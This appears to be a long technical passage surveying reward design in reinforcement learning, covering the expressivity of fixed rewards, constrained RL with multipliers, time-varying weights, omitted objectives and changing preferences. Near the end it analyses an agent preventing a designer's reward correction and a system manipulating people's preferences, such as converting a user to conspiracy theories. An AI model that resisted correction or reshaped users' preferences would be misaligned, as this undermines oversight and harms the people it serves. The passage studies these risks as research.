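If the robot will work in several environments, the designer can combine their constraints and look for one reward that satisfies them all. A task can have a suitable reward in each environment but none that works in all of them. In Abel and colleagues' example, the reward may depend only on which of two rooms the agent is in. The acceptable behaviour keeps the agent in room 1 in one environment and in room 2 in the other, so room 1 must be worth more in the first environment and less in the second. A reward that also depended on the action would solve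 this case, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for such rewards.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they ran the program on random tasks. Their standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Clearly more sets passed the loose test than the strict one. Larger sets passed less often, as did sets whose policies differed more from each other.

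Under Skalse and Abate's rule, when every policy visits every state, a fixed reward can make two policies the only optimal ones if and only if they choose different actions in exactly one state. An environment of this size has 81 policies, which form 3,240 pairs, and 324 of those pairs (10%) meet this condition. Designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, though, so these figures don't show how often a real task can't be written as a fixed reward.

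Abel and colleagues also trained agents on a reward that the program had produced. The environment was a 4-by-3 grid with a flag and a fire, in which the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent chose a direction that couldn't lead into it and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes, agents trained on the program's reward quickly learned one of these policies. Agents trained on the usual reward, +1 for the flag and -1 for the fire, learned slightly different policies, because that reward makes other policies optimal. The comparison favours the program's reward, since the researchers had to specify the acceptable policies to compute it.

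### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate mostly use a stricter standard, which requires a reward to rank all policies, including random ones, as the designer would. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

Suppose the designer ranks policies by their expected totals on several objectives, using any rule. The main theorem is that a fixed reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the objectives can. The proof uses the same visit counts as the linear program. Let m be the list of a policy's visit counts. The policy's expected return under any reward R is then R·m, the sum of each count multiplied by its reward.

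1. Suppose some fixed reward R gives the designer's ranking. Two policies with equal totals on every objective tie in that ranking, so they have the same return under R.
2. Take a policy that gives every action some probability. A small enough change to its visit counts, in any direction d that is possible in the environment, gives the visit counts of another policy.
3. If d leaves the total on every objective unchanged, the two policies tie, so R·d = 0.
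4. R·m therefore changes only when at least one objective's total changes. Because all these quantities are linear in m, R·m must be a weighted sum of the objectives' totals, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

Skalse and Abate compare this with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under the theorem's conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

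The theorem excludes most of the rules designers use to combine objectives. The table assumes two objectives that each rank some policies above others, and whose rankings are neither identical nor exactly opposite.

| Rule for ranking policies | When a fixed reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Compare the first objective, and use the second only to break ties | Never |
| Compare the lower of the two totals | Only if the same objective has the lower total under every policy |
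| Count how many objectives reach their targets | Only if all policies reach the same targets |
| Meet a minimum on the first objective, then maximise the second | Only if every policy meets the minimum, or none can |

The last rule applies to a firm that wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping average collisions within a limit. The previous section gave an example of such a limit that no penalty can express, and the theorem extends this result to any limit that some policies meet and others break.

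A reward that fails this standard can still be usable. If training reliably finds the best policy, the reward only has to rank that policy first, and a large enough penalty can sometimes ensure this. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer could lose by using a fixed reward as an approximation.

### Where weighted sums fail

Suppose a robot delivers to an east and a west district and must follow one of three routes for a whole run. On the first route, it makes 10 deliveries in the east and none in the west. On the second, it makes none in the east and 10 in the west. On the third, it makes 4 in each. No route is worse than another in both districts.

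If the two districts have nonnegative weights a and b, the third route scores 4(a + b). The better of the other two scores 10 times the larger weight, which is at least 5(a + b), so the third route never outscores both of the others. With both weights at 1, the three routes score 10, 10 and 8. With weights of 2 and 1, they score 20, 10 and 12.

As with the steady policy in the previous section, the third route does worse on average than a mixture of the other two. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the first two routes at the start of each run, it averages 5 deliveries in each district. Rejecting the third route is therefore a mistake only if the robot can't randomise or every run has to be balanced.

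More generally, a weighted sum can single out a policy only if, under some weighting, that policy scores higher than every mixture of the others. With equal weights, a third route with 6 deliveries in each district would beat the other two, 12 to 10, while one with 5 in each would tie with them.

No weighted sum makes the coin toss the only best choice either, for the same reason that no penalty made driving on a tenth of steps the only best choice. With equal weights, the coin toss ties with always serving the east, and with any other weights, one of the first two routes is strictly best.

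If the robot could change routes during a run, it could balance each run by favouring the district that had received less so far, but that policy depends on the past. A fixed reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate use this property to explain why a fixed reward can't express the goal of maximising the lower total.

Several rewards, each with a required minimum, can express some tasks that a single reward can't. Skalse and Abate credit Shuwa Miura with proving this in 2022. In the road example, the firm could require an average of at least one trip a day on each road. NS and SN meet both minimums, while NN and SS each miss one. A robot that tosses a coin before every trip also meets both, even though it uses the same road twice on half of all days. The minimums therefore work as intended only if the robot can't randomise.

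*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses Miura's result in an argument about the goals of living things. According to the paper, a scalar reward can combine several drives, such as hunger and thirst, but the obstacle is that some drives act as minimum requirements rather than quantities to maximise.

### Caution about risk

Many people would prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. In a task that ends after one choice, a designer can express this preference by replacing each reward with its square root. The guaranteed reward is then worth 2.24, and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average (half of 3.32).

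This doesn't carry over to tasks in which rewards add up. The designer would need a new reward function whose return over a whole run equals the square root of the old return. Skalse and Abate prove that no fixed reward can do this if the discount factor is at least 0.5. At those discount factors, two fixed rewards that rank all possible sequences of states and actions the same way have returns that differ only by a positive scaling factor and a constant. The square root keeps the ranking but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between returns, which scaling and adding a constant can't do.

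For example, suppose the step rewards are 0, 1 and 3 and the discount factor is 0.5. An endless series of 1s has a return of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. A run that alternates 0 and 3 has a return of 3 × (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …), which is also 2. A second reward function that ranks all runs the same way must preserve this tie, so if it keeps the worst and middle rewards at 0 and 1, its best reward must be 3. Taking the square root of each step's reward would break the tie, because the alternating run's return would fall to about 1.15 while the other stayed at 2.

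The same argument works for any three rewards. When the discount factor is at least 0.5, some sequence of the best and worst rewards has the same discounted total as an endless series of the middle one. This equality fixes the ratio of the gaps on either side of the middle reward. Once these ratios are fixed for every set of three rewards, only the units and the zero point are left to choose.

The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including many that can't happen in a particular environment. If each state can be reached by only one path, the designer can use a reward at the end to apply any function to the total so far. Skalse and Abate object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same reward would have different effects in other environments. Recording the running total in the state, as in the previous section, creates the same one-to-one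 link between totals and states without requiring that knowledge.

### Keeping options open

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state".

In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express a modal task, which is a task stated in terms of what is possible. Suppose a warehouse robot must always be able to get back to its base. A designer who knows the layout can list the places it couldn't return from and attach a penalty to each. But if a task really depends on what is possible, no single reward expresses it in every environment. If someone installs a door that opens from only one side, the designer's list of penalties is out of date, even though the robot's instruction hasn't changed.

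The mathematics follows almost directly from the definitions. The practical objection is that making the list takes a lot of work and requires the designer to know the environment in advance. A designer with an accurate simulator could have a program compute the list, so the objection is strongest for environments that nobody has mapped.

Skalse and Abate explain why such tasks can still be useful. A robot trained in an imperfect simulator may learn to pass very close to danger because the simulated risk is too low. Telling it to avoid states from which it could quickly reach danger leaves a margin for error. They outline, but have not implemented, a method in which the agent separately learns how well it could return to the start from each state, and receives less reward for its main task in states where returning is difficult.

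### How other ways of stating objectives compare

If a task fails these tests, the designer can look for another way to state it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to state a task. For every pair, it checks whether each can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. It finds that five of the more practical ones can each express a task the other four can't.

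| Option | How it scores a policy | A goal that it can express and a fixed reward can't |
|---|---|---|
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Maximise the long-run delivery rate, however bad the first month is |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a run satisfies a logical formula | Deliver eventually, however late |
| Reward machine | Discounted reward that also depends on a small memory | Take a different road from this morning's |
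| Regularised reinforcement learning | Discounted reward minus a function of the action probabilities | Choose each road exactly half of the time |
| Outer nonlinear reward | A function of the expected return | Succeed with at least 50% probability, with no credit for more |

The second row depends on a sudden jump in value that discounted rewards can't produce. Suppose a robot sets out with probability 0.0001 at each step and always delivers once it has set out. It is practically certain to deliver eventually, so it scores 1 on the goal of eventual delivery, while a robot that never sets out scores 0. With a reward of 1 for delivering and a discount factor of 0.99, the first robot's expected return is only about 0.01. As the probability of setting out approaches zero, the expected return falls smoothly towards zero, but the chance of eventual delivery stays at 1 until the probability reaches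 zero, when it drops to 0.

Fixed rewards can express some preferences that some of these options can't. A logical formula is either true or false of a run, so in a deterministic environment it can't rank three deterministic policies first, second and third. A long-run average ignores anything that happens only at the beginning. In a table in their overview, Abel and Ho rate both average reward and temporal logic as more expressive than fixed rewards. Under Subramani and colleagues' definition, neither rating is right, because each option can express some rankings that fixed rewards can't, and fixed rewards can express some that it can't.

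The most expressive options are probably too hard to optimise. One applies an arbitrary function to the return of each run and averages the results. Subramani and colleagues prove that it can express any way of scoring individual runs, but their proof chooses rewards that give every possible run a different return, so the return identifies the run and the function looks up its score. Another option applies a function to the averages of several rewards. To be fully expressive, it needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 40,000 rewards for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions.

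Subramani and colleagues did not assess how hard each option is to optimise, and they considered only policies that depend on the current state. Even the more expressive options can't express every goal. For example, scoring each run and averaging the scores can't express the goal in the table's last row, because any extra score for success makes a 60% chance of success better than a 50% chance. This is the same distinction as in the previous section, between scoring runs before averaging them and averaging them before scoring.

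*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that standard reward machines are unsuitable for tasks that involve counting, and proposes a richer language for such tasks. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), standard reward machines also can't represent rewards that vary by chance.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same construction as Bowling and colleagues to prove that any score for a complete run can be split into rewards for single steps if the state records everything so far. Recording the full history is therefore enough for the rule about the two roads and for a square-root utility, but not for a limit on average collisions, because the firm can't tell from any one run whether a policy has kept to the limit.

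## Changing the weights over time

No fixed reward can express a limit on average collisions, even if the state records everything the robot has done. A penalty that changes while the robot operates can keep it within such a limit. The term "time-varying reward" also has three other meanings, which raise different problems.

| What changes | Why it changes | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
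| A training schedule | A beginner needs room to practise | The collision penalty rises from 10 to 5,000 during training and then stays there |
| Weights that react | A requirement is unmet, or met with room to spare | The penalty rises after a collision and falls a little on every safe step |
| A revised reward | The designer finds an error or omission | The firm adds a penalty for noise after complaints |
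| The preferences themselves | People come to want something else | Residents get used to the robots, or tired of them |

### Raising a penalty during training

Knox and colleagues suggested starting with a small collision weight and raising it as the car improves. For the delivery robot, driving and idling have the same expected reward at a penalty of 19 if the robot crashes on 5% of its trips, 99 at 1%, 999 at 0.1% and 9,999 at 0.01%. If the robot starts at 5%, a designer who wants a final penalty of 5,000 therefore has to start below 19 and raise the penalty no faster than the robot improves.

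Knox and colleagues class this as temporary reward shaping. Once the weight reaches its true value, the best policies are those of the true reward function, whatever the schedule was. The schedule can still affect which policy the robot learns, since the robot may keep behavior it learned during the lenient period.

### Requirements instead of weights

A constrained problem asks the agent to maximise the long-run average of one reward while the averages of others reach set thresholds. In symbols, the agent maximises V₀ subject to Vᵢ ≥ cᵢ for each requirement i, where Vᵢ is the average of reward rᵢ per step and cᵢ is its threshold. The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn it back into a weighted sum:

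r = r₀ + λ₁(r₁ − c₁) + λ₂(r₂ − c₂) + …

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on are called multipliers. The designer doesn't have to guess them, because a simple rule adjusts them after each epoch, a block of steps:

new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ − η(average of rᵢ over the epoch − cᵢ))

If the agent falls short of a requirement's threshold, the multiplier for that requirement rises, so the requirement counts for more in the next epoch. If the agent exceeds the threshold, the multiplier falls, though never below zero. The step size η sets how much the multipliers change for a given shortfall or excess.

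### A task that no fixed weights can solve

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a small monitoring task to show why the multipliers have to change. The agent moves between two regions and a middle area. From the middle, it must go to one of the regions. From a region, it can stay or return to the middle. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle.

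The best it can do is a third of its time in each place, and tossing a coin at every step achieves this. To look for fixed weights that produce the same result, give the agent 1 for each step in the middle, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2. (The thresholds subtract the same amount from every step, so they don't affect the choice.)

| Multipliers | Best behaviour | Share of time in middle, region 1, region 2 |
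|---|---|---|
| Both below 1, λ₁ higher | Alternate between the middle and region 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| λ₁ above 1 and higher than λ₂ | Stay in region 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Any |

If λ₂ is the higher multiplier, the regions swap roles. Equal multipliers below 1 let the agent divide its visits between the regions, but it spends half its time in the middle, so the two regions together get half its time instead of the required two thirds. With equal multipliers above 1, it can stay permanently in whichever region it enters first. Every choice of weights therefore leads to a violation, except for one that makes all policies equally good. The delivery robot had the same problem at a collision penalty of 99, where driving on a tenth of its steps scored the same as every other policy.

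Changing the multipliers over time solves the task. Suppose an epoch has ten steps and η is 0.5, the settings Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used. We ignore the steps needed to cross between regions and assume the agent alternates when staying would be just as good. If the agent alternates during an epoch, the visited region gets half the time, so its multiplier falls by 0.5 × (1/2 − 1/3), or 0.08. The other region gets none, so its multiplier rises by 0.17. If the agent stays in a region for the whole epoch, that region's multiplier falls by 0.33.

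Both multipliers, λ₁ and λ₂, start at zero. If the agent visits region 1 first, λ₁ stays at 0 and λ₂ rises to 0.17, so the agent turns to region 2. The multipliers then become 0.17 and 0.08, followed by 0.08 and 0.25. They continue to climb in this way, and after 23 epochs λ₁ is 0.92 and λ₂ is 1.08. The next six epochs go as follows.

| λ₁ and λ₂ at the start | What the agent does | λ₁ and λ₂ at the end |
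|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 1.08 | Stays in region 2 | 1.08, 0.75 |
| 1.08, 0.75 | Stays in region 1 | 0.75, 0.92 |
| 0.75, 0.92 | Alternates with region 2 | 0.92, 0.83 |
| 0.92, 0.83 | Alternates with region 1 | 0.83, 1.00 |
| 0.83, 1.00 | Alternates with region 2 | 1.00, 0.92 |
| 1.00, 0.92 | Alternates with region 1 | 0.92, 1.08 |

The multipliers are back at their starting values, so the cycle repeats. In each 60-step cycle, the agent spends 20 steps in each place, which is the best result.

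### The guarantee and its assumptions

A multiplier is a running total of how far the agent has fallen behind. With these settings, a multiplier of 1 means the agent is at most 20 steps short of its requirement for that region. Neither multiplier goes above 1.08 in the example, so the shortfall never exceeds 22 steps. Over 10,000 steps, 22 steps is about 0.2% of the agent's time, and this percentage shrinks as the run continues.

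Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. With probability one, the agent meets every requirement in the long run, and its average main reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far any step's reward can be from its threshold. They make three assumptions:

1. Some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin.
2. The rewards are bounded.
3. The average reward over an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average.

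The third assumption may not hold in practice because an epoch can begin in an unusual state. The paper's appendix replaces it with a condition on the length of the epochs. The theorem also assumes that the agent has an optimal policy for any multiplier values, which a trained neural network may not provide.

A smaller η brings the guaranteed reward closer to the optimum, but the multipliers take longer to reach useful values. Lowering η from 0.5 to 0.05 would lengthen the climb in the example from 23 epochs to about 240.

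### Why the multipliers must keep moving after training

Normally, a designer trains an agent, freezes the result and deploys it. Here, freezing the multipliers at any point in the cycle would leave the agent with one of the behaviours in the first table. If they stopped at 0.92 and 1.08, for example, the agent would stay in region 2 forever. The theorem covers the sequence of actions the agent produces while the multipliers change, and doesn't guarantee that any single policy along the way is good.

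Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore add the multipliers to the state. During training, the agent practises with many multiplier values, each held constant, and learns the best behaviour for each. After deployment, the agent stops learning, but the update rule keeps changing the multipliers, which switches the agent from one learned behaviour to another.

A common alternative updates the policy and the multipliers together in small steps. It also meets the requirements on average, but it has to keep learning after deployment, and the policy lags behind the multipliers. In a simulation of the monitoring task, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 epochs and kept growing, but the agent didn't start staying in region 1 until about epoch 390,000.

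They also tested their own method on a larger version, a square with four regions where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. The agent met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. But the requirements took up only half of its time and the task had no main reward to maximise, so the test gives little evidence of how close the method gets to the best reward.

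### What a long-run average allows

The delivery robot must have at most one collision per 1,000 steps, and each trip has a 1% risk of collision. Suppose the penalty rises by 0.999 after each step with a collision and falls by 0.001 after every other step (the update rule with η = 1). The robot drives when the penalty is below 99 and stays idle when it is above 99.

Once the penalty reaches 99, the robot drives until it collides, which takes about 100 trips, and then stays idle for about 900 steps until the penalty comes back down. It drives on a tenth of its steps, as the firm wanted, but customers get no deliveries for long stretches after each collision. A robot that drove on a random tenth of its steps would have the same averages and deliver more steadily.

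The robot does worse before the penalty reaches 99. If the penalty starts at zero, the robot drives on every step for about 11,000 steps and has about 110 collisions, when the limit allows 11. The guarantee still holds, because 99 extra collisions don't change the average over an endless run. A designer who can estimate the final value should start the penalty there.

This delay is one source of a well-known instability. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, multipliers lag behind policy changes during training, so they are too low for a while and then overshoot, and the agent swings between breaking the limit and being too cautious. They add a second penalty that grows with the square of the current violation and takes effect before the multiplier catches up.

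They also object that a limit on the total lets an agent be reckless in one place if it is careful elsewhere. They require the agent to stay within the limit in every state, and train a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. In their experiments, this produced safer behaviour and higher returns than competing methods. Their theory covers environments in which an action always has the same result. If every trip carries some risk, as it does for the delivery robot, an agent can meet such a requirement only by staying idle.

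### Goals about how the agent spends its time

The monitoring task belongs to a larger family of goals that Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. These goals depend on visit frequencies, which are the visit counts from the previous section expressed as shares of the total. Expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, but Zahavy and colleagues let the designer minimise any convex function of them, meaning one that never scores a mixture of two policies worse than the average of their separate scores. Such goals include exploring all states as evenly as possible, matching a human expert's visit frequencies and meeting constraints.

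Some of these goals can't be written as a fixed reward because the agent may need to randomise, as in rock, paper, scissors. Zahavy and colleagues solve this with a game between two players. One is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that maximises its current reward. The other sets that reward in each round, based on what the agent has done so far.

Suppose a robot should use the north and south roads equally often, and its score is the sum of the squared distances of the two frequencies from 1/2. The reward for each road is then 1 − 2d, where d is the share of trips so far that used it. If the first trip goes north, the rewards become -1 for north and +1 for south, so the second trip goes south. Both rewards are now 0, and the robot may go either way. If it goes north again, the rewards become -0.33 and +0.33, and the fourth trip goes south. None of these rewards alone would make the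 robot use both roads equally, but the share of trips on each road approaches one half as the rewards change.

By the general theorem, the average of the agent's visit frequencies approaches the best possible, with an error no larger than the sum of the two players' average regrets. A player's regret is how much worse it did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. For standard algorithms, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

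In a small environment, the designer can turn the averaged frequencies into one policy and stop changing the reward. In the six-epoch cycle above, the agent stayed on 10 of its 20 steps in region 1 and left on the other 10. It also moved from the middle to each region 10 times. A policy that copies these proportions chooses between its two options with equal probability everywhere, which is optimal. This is much harder with neural networks, because averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers.

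The method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy if the goal isn't convex. The previous section's rule about using a different road in the afternoon is one such goal, because averaging the visit frequencies of its two acceptable policies gives a robot that chooses its road by coin toss before every trip.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Weights may also need to change when nothing has gone wrong and every requirement is met. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that this happens whenever an agent combines objectives that discount the future at different rates.

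Suppose objective A has a discount factor of 0.9 and objective B has one of 0.99, and the agent maximises V_A + V_B. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

V_A + V_B = r_A + r_B + 0.9 V′_A + 0.99 V′_B

where V′ is the value from the next step on. To follow the plan that looks best now, the agent must weight the objectives 0.9 to 0.99 at the next step, 0.81 to 0.98 at the one after, and so on. The weight of A relative to B falls by a factor of 0.9/0.99 each time. After ten steps it is (0.9/0.99)¹⁰, or about 0.39.

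An agent that resets to equal weights at every step can end up with the plan it ranks lowest. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
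| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again, and it never starts working. If the weights instead change to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after the first step, working forever is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, which is less, so the agent starts working.

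Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires that each objective satisfy the utility axioms, that the combined preferences do too, that the agent tomorrow agree with today's plan for tomorrow, and that the combined preferences be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. If the objectives can have any discount factors and each objective affects the combination, no fixed combination meets all these conditions. Changing the weights over time does, and it adds only one number per objective to the agent's state. If the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on elapsed time, so the agent needs to track only that.

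The drawback is that the preferences at the first step determine all later choices. In the example with 0.9 and 0.99, the relative weight of objective A is below 0.0001 after 100 steps. If A stands for an impatient customer, the robot will by then almost ignore them, although they are as impatient for today's parcel as they were at the start. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the weights drift back towards their starting values. A parameter η between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the step size above) controls how much the old plan counts.

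He tried this on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps. With η at 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first step's preferences. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. With η at 0, it plays for five steps before settling into the same routine, which is worth 2.635. Giving up 3% of the first step's value was enough to let later preferences count. The right value of η depends on how much the agent's present preferences should control its future behavior, which no theorem determines.

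### Objectives the designer left out

So far, the reward has included every objective that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when it omits some. In their example, a content recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100 because attention and screen space are limited. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality because the other two are hard to measure.

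Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero, and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Rewarded total at its highest | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

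The reward rises throughout, but the true total rises only at first, then falls below its starting value. The weights on revenue and engagement are correct, so the decline comes entirely from what the designers left out.

The first theorem is that if the system reaches a stable state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little to make room for more revenue, so it wouldn't have finished optimising. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall low enough.

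In this model, the agent's indifference to an omitted attribute is harmful because all attributes compete for the same resources. The harm depends largely on that assumption, since the agent gains nothing by reducing an omitted attribute that doesn't use up anything the rewarded ones need.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the designer replace the reward at regular intervals. This doesn't help in the worst case if the system may do anything that raises the current reward, because it could destroy a large amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the designer reacts. The only safe choice is then to switch the system off immediately. They therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to free resources for a rewarded one.

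The designer can then reward whichever attributes have the highest sensitivity, which is the value of a small increase divided by the resources it uses. In the example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.25, and diversity and well-being have 0.08, so the original reward is good. Once all four are at 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value keeps rising under this method as long as the system changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer steps in.

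The guarantee can stop holding before the system reaches the best state. A stronger guarantee requires the system to leave all unrewarded attributes exactly as they are, while the designer rewards the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes together. The system then moves resources from one to the other, and the process converges to the best state.

Both methods require a lot from the designer. The designer left out community well-being because it was hard to measure, but to know when to change the reward, the designer has to know how much a small increase in well-being is worth. The model limits how many attributes a reward can include at once and assumes that the designer can judge all of them.

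The agent also has to permit the changes. Suppose the delivery robot has a collision penalty of 50 and a 1% risk of collision per trip, and it predicts that the firm will raise the penalty to 5,000. Under the current penalty, each trip has an expected reward of 0.49. After the change, the robot would stay idle, which earns 0 under its current reward. If it could prevent the change, it would therefore gain 0.49 per trip by its current reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a 2018 paper, describes several lines of research as aiming to make agents value such changes as people do, or at least be indifferent to them.

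*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* defines an AI system as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Nearly every first attempt at a reward function will differ in this way, so a system that resists correction is likely to keep its errors.

### When people's preferences change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a designer who has one true set of values and updates the reward to follow it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose values change, partly because of what the system does.

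In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it -100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them, and doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns -100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any run longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him.

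Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, changing the person is optimal over a long enough period, because the loss from making the change happens once while the gain recurs at every step.

Planning only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some kinds of influence increase reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's engagement now but lowers their trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

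Scoring everything by the person's original preferences also has drawbacks. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. It can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he is.

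Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock preferences in |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Can't count improvements that the system brings about |
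| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer selects | Somebody has to select it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Often allows only inaction |

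The examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. The difficulty remains even though the designer in these examples knows exactly what people want and how that will change. Adding the person's current preferences to the state would make the reward Markov again, but it wouldn't settle which preferences should count.

The same risk applies to any reward that follows people's reactions. If the firm sets the collision penalty by surveying residents every month, the robot could earn more reward by making residents care less about collisions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' multipliers are less vulnerable because they depend on measured results and fixed thresholds. Their agent also trains with each set of multipliers held constant, so it doesn't learn to influence them.

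### Thresholds are also choices

With multipliers, the firm sets a limit on collisions instead of deciding how many deliveries make up for one, but the limit still implies an exchange rate. If each trip has a 1% risk of collision, halving the limit from one collision per 1,000 steps to one per 2,000 means driving on 5% of steps instead of 10%. Over 1,000 steps, that loses 49.5 deliveries and avoids half a collision, or 99 deliveries per collision avoided. The multiplier settles around this value, so the firm can read the implied trade from it and decide whether that trade is acceptable.

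The exchange rate depends on both the threshold and the circumstances. If better brakes cut the risk to 0.2% per trip, the robot can drive on half of its steps, and the multiplier settles around 499. The firm then gives up five times as many deliveries to avoid each collision, although the threshold hasn't changed. With a fixed penalty, the exchange rate stays constant and the number of collisions varies.

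A threshold can also be impossible to meet. If people trip over the robot even when it is idle, and this alone causes more than one accident per 1,000 steps, the multiplier rises without limit and deliveries soon count for almost nothing.

A fall in risk causes the opposite problem, which is easier to miss. If the risk per trip falls to 0.05%, a robot that drives on every step has one collision per 2,000 steps, well within the limit. The multiplier then falls towards zero, so the robot gains almost nothing by avoiding a collision and would take a slightly faster route even if it doubled the risk. The firm can prevent this by keeping a fixed collision penalty in the main reward alongside the limit, but it then has to choose an exchange rate after all.

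## Making reward depend on internal state or history

The multipliers in the previous section change with how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements. Reward can also depend on other results of the agent's past, such as how hungry it is, how much it has earned so far or which stage of a task it has reached.

### Paying for the reduction of a need

Living things keep quantities such as temperature and body water close to certain levels, called set points. This process is homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin turned it into a reward function, building on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that animals act to reduce their needs. They start from a drive, which measures how far the internal state is from its set points. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, write it as

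d(x) = (|x₁* − x₁|ⁿ + |x₂* − x₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the internal quantities, x₁* and x₂* are their set points, and n and m are whole numbers that the designer chooses. The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

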